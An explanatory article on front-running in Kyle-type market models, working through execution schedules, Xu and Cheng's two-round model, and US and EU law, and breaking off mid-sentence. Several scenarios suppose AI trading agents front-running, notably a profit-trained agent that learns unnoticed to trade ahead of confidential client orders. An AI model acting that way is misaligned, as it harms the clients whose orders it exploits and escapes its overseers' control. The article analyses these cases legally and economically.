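# Front-running of large orders in Kyle-type markets, and whether AI trading agents would do it to each other

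## Large orders, price impact and Kyle's model

Front-running, loosely, is trading ahead of someone else's large order, hoping to profit when that order moves the price. Economists have long asked when this hurts the order's owner, and much of their theory builds on Albert Kyle's 1985 model of how prices form. A further question is whether trading programs that learn their own strategies would front-run one another.

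Suppose a pension fund has to buy 500,000 shares of a stock trading at $20. Sellers are offering 3,000 shares at $20.01, 5,000 at $20.02 and small amounts at higher prices, so the fund would pay much more for most of its shares if it bought them all in a single order. It therefore spreads its buying over the day. By eleven o'clock, a program at another firm has detected a series of purchases, all about the same size and about a minute apart, and predicts that more will follow.

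The fund is the large trader, the participant whose big order others may foresee. The program is an anticipator, which forecasts the large trader's order and can trade on the forecast. There are three separate questions: whether the program can foresee the order, whether it would trade ahead of it, and whether the fund would lose as a result. The fund would not necessarily lose, because a program that buys early may sell to the fund later, when the fund needs sellers. Xu and Cheng (2023) work out this possibility for high-frequency traders in *Are Large Traders Harmed by Front-running HFTs?*

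### How a large order reaches the market

Order flow is the number of shares in buy orders minus the number in sell orders in a round of trading. If buyers want 12,000 shares and sellers bring 9,000, the order flow is plus 3,000. In the models, a market maker sees the total order flow, sets a price and takes the other side of the imbalance, here by selling 3,000 shares. Price impact is how far the price moves per unit of order flow.

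Large traders reduce their price impact by following an execution schedule, which splits the order into smaller ones over time. Practitioners call the original order the parent order and the smaller ones child orders. The simplest schedule, time-weighted average price (TWAP), trades equal amounts at equal intervals. The Bank for International Settlements study *FX execution algorithms and market functioning* (2020) gives the example of selling $60 million for yen over 60 minutes, or about $1 million a minute. Current versions usually vary the timing slightly, because a regular pattern would let other traders predict the rest of the order.

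Stock orders look much the same. *The Anatomy of Trading Algorithms* (Beason and Wahal, 2020) studied 2.3 million parent orders that 961 institutions sent to one large brokerage firm between 2012 and 2016. The average order was to trade $287,000 of stock over 84 minutes, a little under 5% of all trading in that stock in that time. The parent orders produced more than 300 million child orders, or roughly 130 each.

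Traders judge the result by implementation shortfall, the difference between the order's value at the starting price and what its execution yielded or cost. If the fund pays an average of $20.06 a share for stock that stood at $20 when it began buying, its shortfall on a $10 million order is $30,000. That figure combines the impact of the fund's own buying with any price change that would have happened anyway, so shortfall is a poor measure of impact unless it is averaged over many orders.

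### One round of trading

In Kyle's model, buying moves the price because the buyer might know something about the asset's value. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) describes a market for one risky asset with three kinds of participant. An informed trader knows what the asset will turn out to be worth. Noise traders place orders that are random with respect to that value, as when someone sells shares to pay for a house. The market maker sees only the sum of all the orders and cannot tell who placed which.

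The asset's value v is normally distributed with standard deviation σᵥ and mean p₀, which is everyone's best estimate of v before trading. The noise traders' combined order u is independent of v and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σᵤ. The informed trader sees v but not u, and chooses an order x. The market maker then sees the total, y = x + u, and fills it at a price p. Competition keeps the market maker's expected profit at zero, so p equals the expected value of v given y.

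Kyle looked for an equilibrium in which both sides follow straight-line rules:

x = β(v − p₀)

p = p₀ + λ(x + u)

Here β measures how much the informed trader trades for a given gap between value and price, and λ (lambda) is the price impact. Both are still unknown.

Start with the trader, who takes λ as given. Noise orders average zero, so an order of x shares will on average trade at p₀ + λx, and the expected profit is

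(v − p₀ − λx) · x

Each extra share increases the quantity the trader profits on but raises the price of all the others. Expected profit is highest where v − p₀ = 2λx, which gives x = (v − p₀)/(2λ). So β = 1/(2λ), and the trader buys until its own impact has moved the price halfway from p₀ to the true value v.

The market maker, for its part, has to estimate v from y. For normal variables the best estimate is a straight line, whose slope is the covariance of v and y divided by the variance of y:

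λ = βσᵥ² / (β²σᵥ² + σᵤ²)

The numerator reflects how much information the orders carry and the last term how much noise surrounds it. Putting β = 1/(2λ) into this equation and simplifying leaves λ² = σᵥ²/(4σᵤ²), and therefore

λ = σᵥ/(2σᵤ) and β = σᵤ/σᵥ

For a given v the trader expects to make (v − p₀)²/(4λ). Averaged over all the values v might take, that comes to σᵥσᵤ/2.

Some numbers help. Suppose a thinly traded share has a public estimate of $50, with σᵥ = $2 and σᵤ = 10,000 shares. Then λ is $2 divided by 20,000 shares, or $0.10 per 1,000 shares, and the informed trader's expected profit is $10,000. Now let the trader learn that the share is really worth $53. With λ at that level, its choices look like this:

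| Shares bought | Expected price | Gain per share | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $50.50 | $2.50 | $12,500 |
| 10,000 | $51.00 | $2.00 | $20,000 |
| 15,000 | $51.50 | $1.50 | $22,500 |
| 20,000 | $52.00 | $1.00 | $20,000 |
| 30,000 | $53.00 | $0.00 | $0 |

An informed trader with β = 5,000 shares per dollar buys 5,000 shares when the asset is worth $1 more than the public estimate, and 15,000 when it is worth $3 more. In equilibrium, informed orders and noise orders have the same variance, so when 10,000 net purchases arrive, the market maker's best guess is that 5,000 of them came from the informed trader. An informed purchase of that size suggests the asset is worth $1 more than the public estimate, so the market maker raises the price by $1, consistent with λ, the price impact per share.

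The informed trader's average profit of $10,000 comes from the noise traders, because the market maker breaks even on average. The market maker can still lose heavily on a particular draw, as it does when v turns out well above the price at which it sold. The noise traders' loss can also be computed directly. A noise order of u shares moves the price against itself by λu, which costs λu² in total and λσᵤ² on average, again equal to σᵥσᵤ/2. Kyle does not explain why noise traders accept this loss, only assuming that they have other reasons to trade. A pension fund that buys because its members have paid in new savings is a noise trader in this sense, however large its order, and so loses money on average in the model.

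The right measure of harm from front-running depends on whether the large trader is informed. An informed trader who buys 15,000 shares at $51.50, when the price started at $50, has a shortfall of $22,500 but still profits because the shares are worth $53. A front-runner could reduce that profit, so the profit is the relevant measure. An uninformed trader has no private gain to offset the cost, so the relevant measure is the shortfall.

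Noise trading benefits the informed trader because it hides the trader's order. If σᵤ doubles to 20,000 shares, λ falls to $0.05 per 1,000 shares, the trader doubles its order, and its expected profit rises to $20,000. Prices remain as informative as before, because the extra informed trading exactly offsets the extra noise. Half of the initial variance in v remains after the round, whatever the amount of noise.

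Kyle's solution is closely related to a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution concept in game theory, in which no participant can do better by changing only its own strategy. In many games, the participants could still all do better by acting jointly. Kyle's informed trader meets the equilibrium condition directly. The market maker in the original paper follows a break-even rule and doesn't maximise anything, but Kyle pointed out that two or more risk-neutral bidders, competing on price after seeing the order flow, would arrive at the same rule. *A New Approach for the Continuous Time Kyle-Back Strategic Insider Equilibrium Problem* (2025) recasts the continuous-time version as an actual game, in which the market maker's move amounts to a guess about the trader's strategy that is correct in equilibrium.

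### Many rounds, and an order still to come

After one round, the price has covered only half the distance to v, on average. An informed trader who could trade again would therefore do so, and would hold back in the first round to avoid worsening the price in the second. Kyle's full model allows any number of rounds. In each, the trader's order is proportional to the gap between v and the latest price, and the market maker updates the price in proportion to the new order flow. How much the trader holds back depends on the market's depth, which is the order flow needed to move the price by a dollar. The trader holds back more if it expects the market to be deeper later, and less if it expects it to be shallower.

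Kyle's equations can be solved for two rounds of trading, with the same $2 of uncertainty and the same total noise variance split equally between the rounds. The price impact is then about $0.13 per 1,000 shares in the first round and $0.12 in the second. A trader who knows the share is worth $53 buys about 7,100 shares in the first round, which raises the price by about $0.92 on average, and then about 8,800 more in the second. Averaged over all values of v, the trader's expected profit is about $12,400, compared with $10,000 in a single round.

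As rounds become more frequent, the expected profit rises towards σᵥσᵤ, double the one-round figure, or $20,000 here. Price impact settles at a constant σᵥ/σᵤ, or $0.20 per 1,000 shares. The trader earns more even though each share moves the price further, because it buys in small pieces as the price rises and gets the early ones cheaply, whereas in the one-round market it pays the final price for every share. By the close the price has reached v and reflects all the private information.

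After the first round, the trader is almost certain to order 8,800 shares in the second, but nobody who has seen only the public order flow could foresee this. The price after round one is already the best estimate of v from that flow, so to an outsider the remaining gap is as likely to be negative as positive, and the expected next order is zero. Kyle uses this property in the proof. Someone who could pick out the trader's own first order from the total could predict most of what the trader will do next, because that order is proportional to v − p₀ and its size, 7,100 shares, would reveal the $53.

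Real order flow is easier to forecast than order flow in Kyle's model. As BIS notes, it has long memory, meaning that buying tends to follow buying over long stretches, probably because large traders split their orders. A TWAP program buying for a pension fund does not stop when the price reaches fair value, as Kyle's informed trader would, and it leaves a trail in public data that Kyle's model rules out. An order can also leave a trace without trading. Kyle's participants send market orders, which trade at whatever price results. Fewer than 0.4% of the child orders that Beason and Wahal examined were market orders, and most were limit orders, which specify a price and may wait. Within ten seconds of arriving, even orders that waited passively at or behind the best available price moved quotes by 0.84 basis points (hundredths of a percent), compared with 2.03 for orders priced to trade at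 once. Kyle's equilibrium is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to spot a large order, but a good guide to what the order would cost if nobody spotted it. Any claim that an anticipator harms or helps the large trader needs that cost as a baseline.

### Impact from beliefs and impact by assumption

A second family of models starts from the large trader's practical problem and takes price impact as given. In the best-known of these, *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions*, Almgren and Chriss (1999) studied how to trade a fixed quantity by a deadline. They assumed two kinds of impact. Permanent impact shifts the price for at least the rest of the order, while temporary impact worsens the price only for the slice being traded. In the simplest version, both are proportional to the speed of trading.

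If the fund's purchase of 500,000 shares permanently raises the price by $0.10, the fund buys its first shares before the rise and its last shares after nearly all of it. It therefore pays about $0.05 a share extra on average, or $25,000 in all, whatever schedule it follows, provided the slices are small. If buying evenly over the whole day also adds a temporary $0.01 a share, the fund pays another $5,000. The total, leaving aside the bid-ask spread, is $30,000, which is the shortfall in the earlier example. Buying in half a day means trading twice as fast, which doubles the temporary part to $10,000.

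Only the temporary part depends on the schedule, and trading equal slices over all the available time minimizes it. TWAP is therefore the cheapest schedule on average in this model, but it exposes the fund to a day's worth of price swings. Almgren and Chriss show that a trader who dislikes risk should trade somewhat faster at the start, which removes much of that risk at very little extra expected cost. The best schedule follows from the size of the order, the deadline and a few market parameters, so the trader can work it out before the first trade and stick to it. A rival who knew those inputs could work it out too, but the model contains no rival, so the trader has no reason to be unpredictable.

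The two approaches differ in where the impact coefficient comes from. In Kyle's model, it comes from the market maker's belief that purchases are evidence the asset is worth more. If the market maker knew that a particular 500,000 shares were going to a pension fund with new savings to invest, it would disregard them and the price would not move. In the Almgren-Chriss model, those shares move the price by the same $0.10 whoever buys them and whatever anyone knows. The difference matters when an anticipator is present, because Kyle's market maker will reinterpret the order flow if it knows that someone may be trading ahead, and λ will change. In the Almgren-Chriss model, impact is fixed by assumption, so the anticipator's trades just add to everyone else's.

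Data do not easily settle the matter, partly because both models predict a positive slope between order flow and price. Aldridge (2026), in *Liquidity Premium and Investment Horizons*, estimated Kyle's λ for US stocks from 2020 to 2025, in one version by regressing price changes on net order flow within each month. Order flow was associated with returns in the same month and the next. The link between the estimated λ and later returns was less robust, and its sign and size depended on how Aldridge set up the regression. BIS attributes impact both to the information an order may carry and to the order using up the available offers, and most real orders presumably have some of each effect.

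### Two kinds of AI trader

Traders in Kyle's model know the model and calculate their best strategy from it. AI trading agents acquire their behaviour in other ways, and whether they end up near the Nash equilibrium is an open question in each case.

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and reward. It observes its situation, acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (the rule that takes it from what it observes to what it does) so that actions with good results become more likely. A program learning to execute large orders might observe the price, the shares left to buy and the time remaining, then choose the size of the next slice. Its reward is higher when the shortfall is lower, and it trains on thousands or millions of simulated orders. A trading program that has learned its policy this way is a trained agent. If trading ahead of a rival raises its reward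 in the simulation, it may discover front-running without being told about it, but it has no opportunity to do so if the simulation contains no rival. In *Deep Investing in Kyle's Single Period Model*, Friedrich and Teichmann (2020) got two neural networks to settle on Kyle's solution, though by minimising a formula for each network's losses rather than by trial and reward.

A language-model agent is a trading program that uses a large language model to choose its orders. A large language model is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to continue a passage. The model receives information as text, such as prices, news or the agent's own earlier notes, and ordinary software turns its answer into an order. Such an agent can trade in a market without first being trained in it. The model's training text almost certainly included material on front-running, including the fact that some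 forms are illegal, and the agent's operator can instruct it in plain English to front-run or not to.

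## What counts as front-running

Regulators commonly use "front-running" in a narrow sense, to mean misusing confidential knowledge of an order, as when a broker buys for itself before filling a client's purchase. Economists often use the term more broadly, for any trade made ahead of an order the trader foresees. The program that spotted the pension fund's purchases would be front-running in the broad sense if it bought before the next one, but not in the narrow sense, because it worked only from public trades.

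Classifying a case requires knowing how the anticipator learned of the order, when it trades relative to the order, and which side it takes when the order arrives. Legality depends mostly on how it learned of the order, and timing determines whether the trade is front-running. The side it takes has little effect on either, but it considerably affects what the large trader pays. An anticipator that buys ahead of the fund and sells when the fund's order arrives is a round-tripper. One that buys ahead and keeps buying alongside the fund is a small informed trader, because it behaves like someone with a little private information about the asset.

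The table assumes that the large trader is buying.

| Conduct | How it knows of the order | When it trades | Its side when the order arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker misusing a client's order | The client told it in confidence | Before the order | Either |
| Round-tripper using public data | Inference from public order flow | Before the order | Sells |
| Small informed trader using public data | Inference from public order flow | Before the order | Keeps buying |
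| Back-runner | Inference from the large trader's past orders | Alongside later orders | Buys |
| Predatory trader | Knows that someone is forced to buy | Before or alongside the order | Buys, then sells afterwards |
| Market maker moving its quotes | Any of these | Only when the order arrives | Sells, at a higher price |

Front-running is harder to distinguish from back-running when a large order is split into slices. A program that notices the fund's purchases at eleven o'clock is too late to trade ahead of the morning's slices but can still trade ahead of the afternoon's. Having inferred that the fund will keep buying, the program is front-running the rest of the order if it buys before the next slice, and back-running if its purchases reach the market together with the fund's later ones.

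In predatory trading, a rival exploits a large trader who cannot wait for a better price. For example, a hedge fund may have to sell by Friday because its lender demands repayment. A rival who knows this can sell too, push the price down further and buy back cheaply the following week. If the rival starts selling before the hedge fund does, it is also front-running.

A market maker can make the pension fund pay more without trading ahead of it. If it expects heavy buying, it might raise its offer from $20.01 to $20.05 and wait. The effect on the fund is much the same as if a front-runner had bought up the cheaper shares, but the market maker has only sold shares. If it also buys shares beforehand, to have them ready for the fund, it is front-running in the broad sense. Dealers who do this for a client's expected order call it pre-hedging, and whether it is legitimate is disputed.

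### What the law forbids

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees brokerage firms in the United States. Its *5270. Front Running of Block Transactions* bars a member firm from trading a security while the firm has material, non-public information about an imminent block transaction in it. A block is generally 10,000 shares or more, so the pension fund's order is fifty times the threshold. The ban also covers options and other instruments tied to the security, and trades for customers whom the firm has tipped off. A firm may trade beforehand to help fill the client's order if the client consents and the firm minimizes any harm to the client.

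An order split into slices still counts as one block if the whole could move the market, and information about it becomes public only after the last slice has traded and been publicly reported. A broker handling the fund's purchase therefore cannot buy at eleven o'clock and argue that anyone could have seen the morning's slices. The rule does not appear to cover an outside firm that worked out the order from those slices alone, because that firm has no non-public information.

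The rule also doesn't require the client to lose money. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Suspends Broker for Sharing Block Trade Information* describes a broker who told customers about coming block trades, and those customers placed 111 orders ahead of the trades. FINRA found that institutional customers got worse prices in 35 instances, at a cost of about $71,000. The broker accepted an 18-month suspension.

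The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) distinguished misuse of order information from inference in its *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010), which sought public comment on possible rules. The SEC described a trading firm that detects a large buyer, buys first, and may then sell to the same buyer. The law already prohibited this if the firm had breached a duty to the buyer or misappropriated its order information. The SEC called cases without such misconduct "order anticipation". Its examples were software that recognises patterns in public data and "pinging", which means sending orders to locate large traders. The SEC asked whether order anticipation needed regulating, but the release did not itself restrict it. The SEC assumed that the large buyer suffers when a firm trades in front of it, even if the firm later sells to that buyer.

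Inference is lawful in the United States partly because the Supreme Court has held that there is no general duty between all participants in the market, as Manabat (2026) explains in *Artificial Insider*. Someone who trades on non-public information commits fraud only by breaching a particular duty, which since a 1997 decision can be a duty to the source of the information. People other than brokers can owe such a duty. Jones Day's *IOSCO Report Provides Guidance that Can Help Dealers Avoid Insider Trading Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of Lawrence Billimek, a trader at the investment manager TIAA-CREF, who admitted misappropriating confidential information to trade ahead of market-moving trades and was sentenced to 70 months in prison.

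European law instead bases its ban on the information a trader has. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2014), known as the Market Abuse Regulation, bars people from trading on information they know, or ought to know, is inside information. This includes precise, price-sensitive information about pending orders that a client has conveyed, or that someone knows from managing a fund or a firm's own trading account. A recent amendment introduced this wording, and lawyers describe its reach differently. Mondaq's *Listing Act Part 2 Market Abuse Changes* says the old version applied only to the executing broker or manager, while the new one applies to anyone aware of the order. Chambers' *The EU Listing Act* treats the change as a clarification. The broad reading fits the purpose of the ban, but the text still specifies where the information must come from.

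The European Union also attached recitals, which are explanatory statements that guide interpretation. One provides that estimates based on publicly available data are not inside information merely because someone trades on them. That should protect the program watching the fund's slices. Another confirms that market makers can carry on their normal business while holding inside information, but this protection does not cover front-running.

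US and European rules may treat quotes differently. FINRA's rule concerns orders that a firm causes to be executed. The European ban also covers using inside information to cancel or amend an existing order, and a market maker's quotes on an exchange are orders. Read literally, the European ban could prohibit a market maker with confidential knowledge of the fund's purchase from raising its existing offers, even before it trades any shares.

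The EU Court of Justice's recent judgment in *Brännelius* has made it less clear when information counts as public in Europe. Two shareholders sold within minutes of a Swedish bus company losing a contract. The contracting authority had already emailed the result to 27 recipients, but the company had not yet announced it. The court held that the information would become public only when the company disclosed it in the prescribed way. In *When Is Information Public Under the European Market Abuse Regulation?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), Giltjes and Pijls accept that the key paragraph reads like a general rule, but argue that it makes sense only as a ruling on the facts of that case. Front-running supports their view. Under a general rule, a firm that deduced a pension fund's order from public trades might hold information that could never become public, because the company whose shares are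 being traded cannot announce an order it doesn't know about.

### Two clients of one vendor

Suppose a software vendor runs one agent that executes the pension fund's order and another that trades for a hedge fund. The hedge fund's agent finds the pension fund's instructions in a shared log file and buys first. This is front-running in the narrow sense because the agent used confidential information to trade ahead of the order.

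It is less clear who broke the law. A vendor that is not a brokerage firm may fall outside FINRA's rule. US prosecutors would then have to show that someone breached a duty of confidence to the pension fund, and an accidental leak is not obviously fraud by anyone. In Europe, the hedge fund would be liable if it ought to have known what information its agent was using, but it might have had no practical way to find out. *Public Summary AI in Capital Markets*, from the Dutch markets regulator AFM, lists limited transparency from outside vendors among the obstacles to future oversight.

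Firms normally deal with this problem by separating the people who know about client orders from the people who trade. EU law protects a company whose procedures ensure that the "natural person" who made the trading decision did not have the inside information. If an AI agent made the decision, there may be no such person. *Artificial Intelligence and EU Insider Regulation* (Poelzig and Dittrich, 2025) finds it uncertain how the law should attribute an autonomous system's information and conduct to anyone.

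The hedge fund's agent could become unusually good at predicting this pension fund's orders without a leak, if the vendor trained a shared model on every client's past orders. The rules leave open whether trading on those predictions counts as front-running. Past orders are not pending, and FINRA's rule stops applying once information goes stale. But the forecast doesn't come from public data, so the European allowance for estimates does not clearly cover it. This looks closer to misuse than to inference, because the vendor received the orders in confidence.

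### Two firms running the same model

Now suppose the pension fund and a trading firm share no vendor except the one that licenses them both the same language model. The trading firm describes the market to its own copy, asks how it would buy 500,000 shares by the close, and trades ahead of the purchases it predicts. If the forecast is good, this is front-running in the broad sense, even though no confidential information has passed between the fund and the firm.

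Under current rules it looks lawful. In the United States, the trading firm owes the pension fund no duty. In Europe, the firm did not get the forecast from a client or from managing an account, and an estimate of this kind is probably permissible, though it is arguable whether a licensed model's output is "publicly available data". Poelzig and Dittrich discuss a wider worry about "structural insider trading", where self-learning algorithms may process data so much better than people that their advantage amounts to an insider's. A court that accepted this idea might apply it to a firm that can consult its rival's decision-maker.

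In the speech *AI, Finance, Movies, and the Law*, Gary Gensler (2024), then chair of the SEC, warned that if thousands of financial firms relied on a handful of underlying models, they would all make similar decisions and destabilise the market. Front-running between users of the same model is a different problem.

The legal position changes if the trading firm also obtains the pension fund's private instructions to its agent, such as a price limit or deadline. Any customer can study how the model generally behaves, but the instructions belong to the fund. If the firm got them through a breach of confidence, running them through an identical model to predict the fund's order would be misuse.

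### An order revealed in a message

Agents may also learn about orders by negotiating. Suppose the pension fund's agent tells another firm's agent that it needs 500,000 shares today and asks for a price on 50,000 of them. The second agent buys 50,000 shares in the market and then sells them to the fund at a higher price. It is a round-tripper acting on information the fund itself provided.

In the United States, much depends on whether the recipient had accepted a duty of confidence. A message to a stranger does not obviously create one, although a brokerage firm could still fall under FINRA's rule if the block was imminent. In Europe, the recipient would be barred from trading if the amended definition covers anyone aware of a pending order. On a narrower reading, it might matter whether the fund was the recipient's client. The sender could also break the law, because disclosing inside information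 is unlawful outside the normal course of one's work. The European Union has a procedure for sounding out investors before some large transactions, in which the recipient first agrees to receive inside information and not to trade on it. It covers large sellers and takeover bidders, but not a fund that is only buying shares.

Human dealers already receive requests like this, and they often pre-hedge in response. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), a body of market regulators, published recommendations on the practice in November 2025. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Summary of IOSCO's Pre-Hedging Final Report*, a dealer pre-hedges when it trades for itself after learning of a client's likely transaction, but before the client has agreed terms, in order to manage the resulting risk. The law firm CMS notes that IOSCO's final definition also requires the dealer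 to intend to benefit the client.

Not everyone accepts the distinction between pre-hedging and front-running. Boris Molls, who runs markets at the manager of BT's pension scheme, called pre-hedging "in most instances just another word for front-running" in The DESK's *IOSCO sets pre-hedging guard rails, amid calls for ban*. Courts have also struggled with it. Prosecutors charged Mark Johnson, HSBC's former head of foreign exchange, over trades that colleagues placed before a client's large currency deal. According to Jones Day, a central question at his trial was whether those trades were legitimate pre-hedging or a misuse of the client's confidence. The jury convicted him, but the conviction was overturned after a later challenge to the jury instructions.

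The test of intention to benefit the client is awkward to apply to an AI agent. If the agent was rewarded in training only for its own firm's profit, the firm would have trouble showing that the agent's trades were meant to help anyone else.

### Front-running that nobody intended

Suppose a brokerage firm trains an agent to maximise trading profit and lets it see all the firm's data, including client orders that have not yet traded. The agent learns by trial and reward to buy whenever a large client purchase is waiting. Nobody told it to do this, and nobody at the firm has noticed. This is still front-running in the narrow sense, which depends on the source of the knowledge and the timing of the trade, not on anyone's intention. FINRA's rule does not mention intention either, though the firm might argue that it did not "have" information that only its software had read. That argument seems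 weak, because the client gave the order to the firm.

A fraud case would require more, because, as Gensler pointed out, many US anti-fraud provisions require intent or at least negligence. Drawing on work by Robin Feldman and Kara Stein, he distinguished between harm that someone programs an algorithm to cause, harm that its user should have predicted, and harm that nobody could have predicted. He thought that most cases would fall into the first two groups, and that firms must test their models for front-running before and after deployment. The brokerage firm in the example could hardly claim that the harm was unpredictable, because it rewarded profit and supplied the client orders. Courts would find it harder to decide a case in which the agent got around sensible safeguards.

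European law presumes that anyone who trades while holding inside information has used it, unless the trader can show otherwise. People disagree over whether good safeguards should be enough to rebut that presumption. An article on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that they should. A company with adequate procedures already has a defence when an employee does something it could not reasonably control, and the same reasoning could apply to an autonomous system. Poelzig and Dittrich call this a "compliance by design" defence. But the existing defence protects companies whose decision-maker did not have the inside information, and this agent did. A recital that excuses companies for abuse by employees if the companies took all reasonable measures to prevent it offers better support, but it too refers to natural persons.

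Neither the US Congress nor the SEC has adopted insider-trading rules specific to AI, according to Manabat, who considers the existing law insufficient. A 2023 bill mentioned by Gensler would have made anyone deploying an AI model liable for its conduct unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The European proposal is similar, though one starts from strict liability and the other from a defence. Some brokers are trying to settle liability directly with their customers. *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* (Adoni, 2026) reports that Robinhood told Finance Magnates that customers are "solely responsible" for their agents' actions. Adoni doubts that regulators will let traders carry all of the blame.

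Most of these difficulties disappear if the agent never sees client orders. If it learns from public trades alone to buy ahead of the pension fund, it is doing what the SEC called order anticipation. A firm could do that deliberately without breaking the rules on misused order information, so it makes little legal difference that the agent learned to do it unprompted.

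## Anticipators who unwind when the order arrives

A round-tripper that buys early raises the price before the large trader can buy, but it then sells when the large trader needs a seller. Either effect could be larger.

Xu and Cheng compared them in a paper first circulated in 2022 as *Are Front-running HFTs Harmful?*. The paper adds one anticipator and one extra round of trading to Kyle's one-round market. Its large trader is informed, so harm to that trader means a lower expected profit. Studying an uninformed large trader, such as the pension fund, requires a different kind of model, usually one that takes price impact as given.

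### The two-round model

Events happen in this order:

1. The large trader learns the asset's value v and sends a market order for i shares. The order is slow to reach the market and does not execute until round two.
2. The anticipator receives a forecast of the order, î = i + z. The error z is normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation σz, and has nothing to do with i.
3. In round one, the anticipator buys x shares. Noise traders who are fast enough to trade at this stage place a combined order u₁. The market maker sees only the total, y₁ = x + u₁, and sets the price p₁.
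4. In round two, the large order executes alongside a combined order u₂ from slower noise traders. The anticipator must now sell everything it bought. The market maker sees y₂ = i + u₂ − x and sets the price p₂.

If the large trader is selling, all the signs reverse. Xu and Cheng do not model how the anticipator makes its forecast.

As in Kyle's model, each price is the market maker's best estimate of v, given all the order flow so far:

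p₁ = E(v | y₁)

p₂ = E(v | y₁, y₂)

The market maker therefore knows that an anticipator may be present and allows for this when it interprets the early order flow. It also uses what it learned in round one to set the price in round two.

Two ratios determine the outcome. The fast-noise ratio, θ₁ = σ₁²/σ₂², is the variance of noise orders in round one divided by their variance in round two. The signal-noise ratio, θz = σz²/σ₂², measures how inaccurate the forecast is, and is zero when the forecast is perfect.

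Xu and Cheng looked for a linear equilibrium, in which the large trader orders i = α(v − p₀) and the anticipator buys x = βî. They proved that exactly one such equilibrium exists whenever there is any fast noise, and that β is between 0 and 1. The anticipator therefore always front-runs, but buys fewer shares than it expects the large trader to order.

The baseline for judging the harm from an anticipator is the same market without one. Round one would then contain only noise trades, so the market maker would leave the price at p₀ and fast noise traders would lose nothing on average. Round two would be identical to Kyle's market.

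### Why the effect can go either way

The two effects are easiest to separate when the forecast is perfect, so that x = βi. By the end of round two, the market maker has seen

y₁ = βi + u₁

y₂ = (1 − β)i + u₂

whereas in Kyle's market it would have seen only i + u₂. In effect, the anticipator has moved a fraction β of the large order from round two to round one. The order is harder to detect in round two, because less of it remains among the same amount of noise. But part of it now shows up in round one, where there was previously nothing to detect.

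The market maker learns from both rounds, and the information in independent observations adds up. Together they reveal as much about i as a single round of Kyle's model would if the variance of the noise were

σ₂² / [(1 − β)² + β²/θ₁]

An informed trader's expected profit in Kyle's market is proportional to the standard deviation of the noise. The large trader therefore gains from the anticipator if the bracket is less than 1 and loses if it is more than 1. The term (1 − β)² is below 1 because the anticipator sells in round two. The term β²/θ₁ comes from its early buying and is large when there is little fast noise.

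The anticipator chooses β to maximize its profit, x(p₂ − p₁). Buying more raises the price it pays and also lowers the price it gets when it sells, because its sales offset part of the large order. Suppose there is so much fast noise that early buying doesn't move the price. The anticipator then buys at p₀ and sells at a price above p₀ by some multiple of i − x, the part of the order its sales have not offset. Its profit is proportional to x(i − x), which is highest when x is half of i. With less fast noise, early buying is more expensive, so the anticipator buys a smaller fraction of i.

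The anticipator therefore never front-runs more than half the order. When it front-runs exactly half, the market maker sees only half of the large order in round two and learns nothing from round one. The large trader can then order twice as many shares as in Kyle's market while moving the price by the same amount, so its profit doubles, which Xu and Cheng show is the most it can gain.

Between the extremes, with a perfect forecast, β follows from a cubic equation. Writing r for β/(1 − β), it is

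2r³ + θ₁r − θ₁ = 0

The anticipator buys 37% of the order in advance if fast and slow noise have equal variance (θ₁ = 1), and 21% if fast noise has a twentieth of slow noise's variance (θ₁ = 0.05).

Take the earlier example of the $50 share that the large trader knows is worth $53, with slow noise now having the standard deviation of 10,000 shares. The formulas give these average results, rounded:

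| | No anticipator | θ₁ = 1 | θ₁ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the anticipator buys in round one | none | 7,600 | 2,600 |
| Price in round one | $50.00 | $50.62 | $51.10 |
| Shares the large trader buys in round two | 15,000 | 20,500 | 12,300 |
| Price in round two | $51.50 | $51.50 | $51.50 |
| Large trader's profit | $22,500 | $30,800 | $18,400 |
| Anticipator's profit | none | $6,700 | $1,000 |

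The large trader pays $51.50 in every case, halfway to v, just as in Kyle's market. The anticipator changes how many shares the large trader can buy before the price reaches that level. Implementation shortfall would give the wrong answer here because it is highest, at $30,800, in the case where the large trader does best.

In Kyle's market, every 1,000 shares of the large order raise the price by 10 cents. With plentiful fast noise, they raise it by 7.3 cents, of which 1.9 come from the anticipator's early buying and 5.4 from what is left of the order in round two. With scarce fast noise, they raise it by 12.2 cents, of which 7.1 come from early buying.

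### When the large trader gains

With a perfect forecast, the large trader breaks even when the bracket equals 1. Combining that condition with the cubic equation gives

θ₁ = (2√3 − 3)/3 ≈ 0.155

Above this threshold, the large trader gains from the anticipator no matter how accurate the forecast is. The threshold is a variance ratio of 0.155, so fast noise reaches it with a standard deviation only about 39% as large as that of slow noise.

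Below the threshold, the large trader gains only if the forecast is poor enough. The signal-noise ratio must exceed

[θ₁ + 5 − 2√(4θ₁² + 10θ₁ + 5)] / (5θ₁)

which is about 1.42 when θ₁ is 0.05. In the share example, that corresponds to a typical forecast error of 11,900 shares, while the large order itself has a standard deviation of 10,000. The forecast must therefore usually be wrong by more than the size of the order. When θ₁ is 0.001, the required ratio is about 105, and the typical error is ten times the order.

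Even then, the large trader gains little. With θ₁ at 0.05, a perfect forecast reduces its profit by 18%, whereas the amount of forecast error that is best for it raises its profit only 2.5% above the baseline. Anywhere below the threshold, the gain is at most about 7.5%. In a market with little fast noise, a bad forecast may therefore save the large trader from a loss, but it would add little to its profit.

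When fast noise is very scarce, the anticipator can greatly reduce the large trader's profit while trading very little. With θ₁ at 0.001 and a perfect forecast, it buys only 7% of the order in advance. In the share example, it earns about $23 on average, but the large trader's average profit falls from $10,000 to about $4,100. There are so few other orders in round one that even a small purchase reveals the large order. Without any fast noise, the market maker could infer the anticipator's forecast directly from its order, and front-running would earn nothing. Xu and Cheng found that no straight-line equilibrium exists in that case.

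If θ₁ is at least one half, the large trader's profit falls steadily as the forecast gets worse. With θ₁ at 1, for instance, it makes 37% more than the baseline when the forecast is perfect, and 29% more when the forecast error has the same variance as slow noise.

An anticipator that trusts its forecast less buys less in round one, which helps the large trader, but it also has less to sell in round two. Which matters more depends on how heavily the final price reflects each round's order flow. The market maker sets

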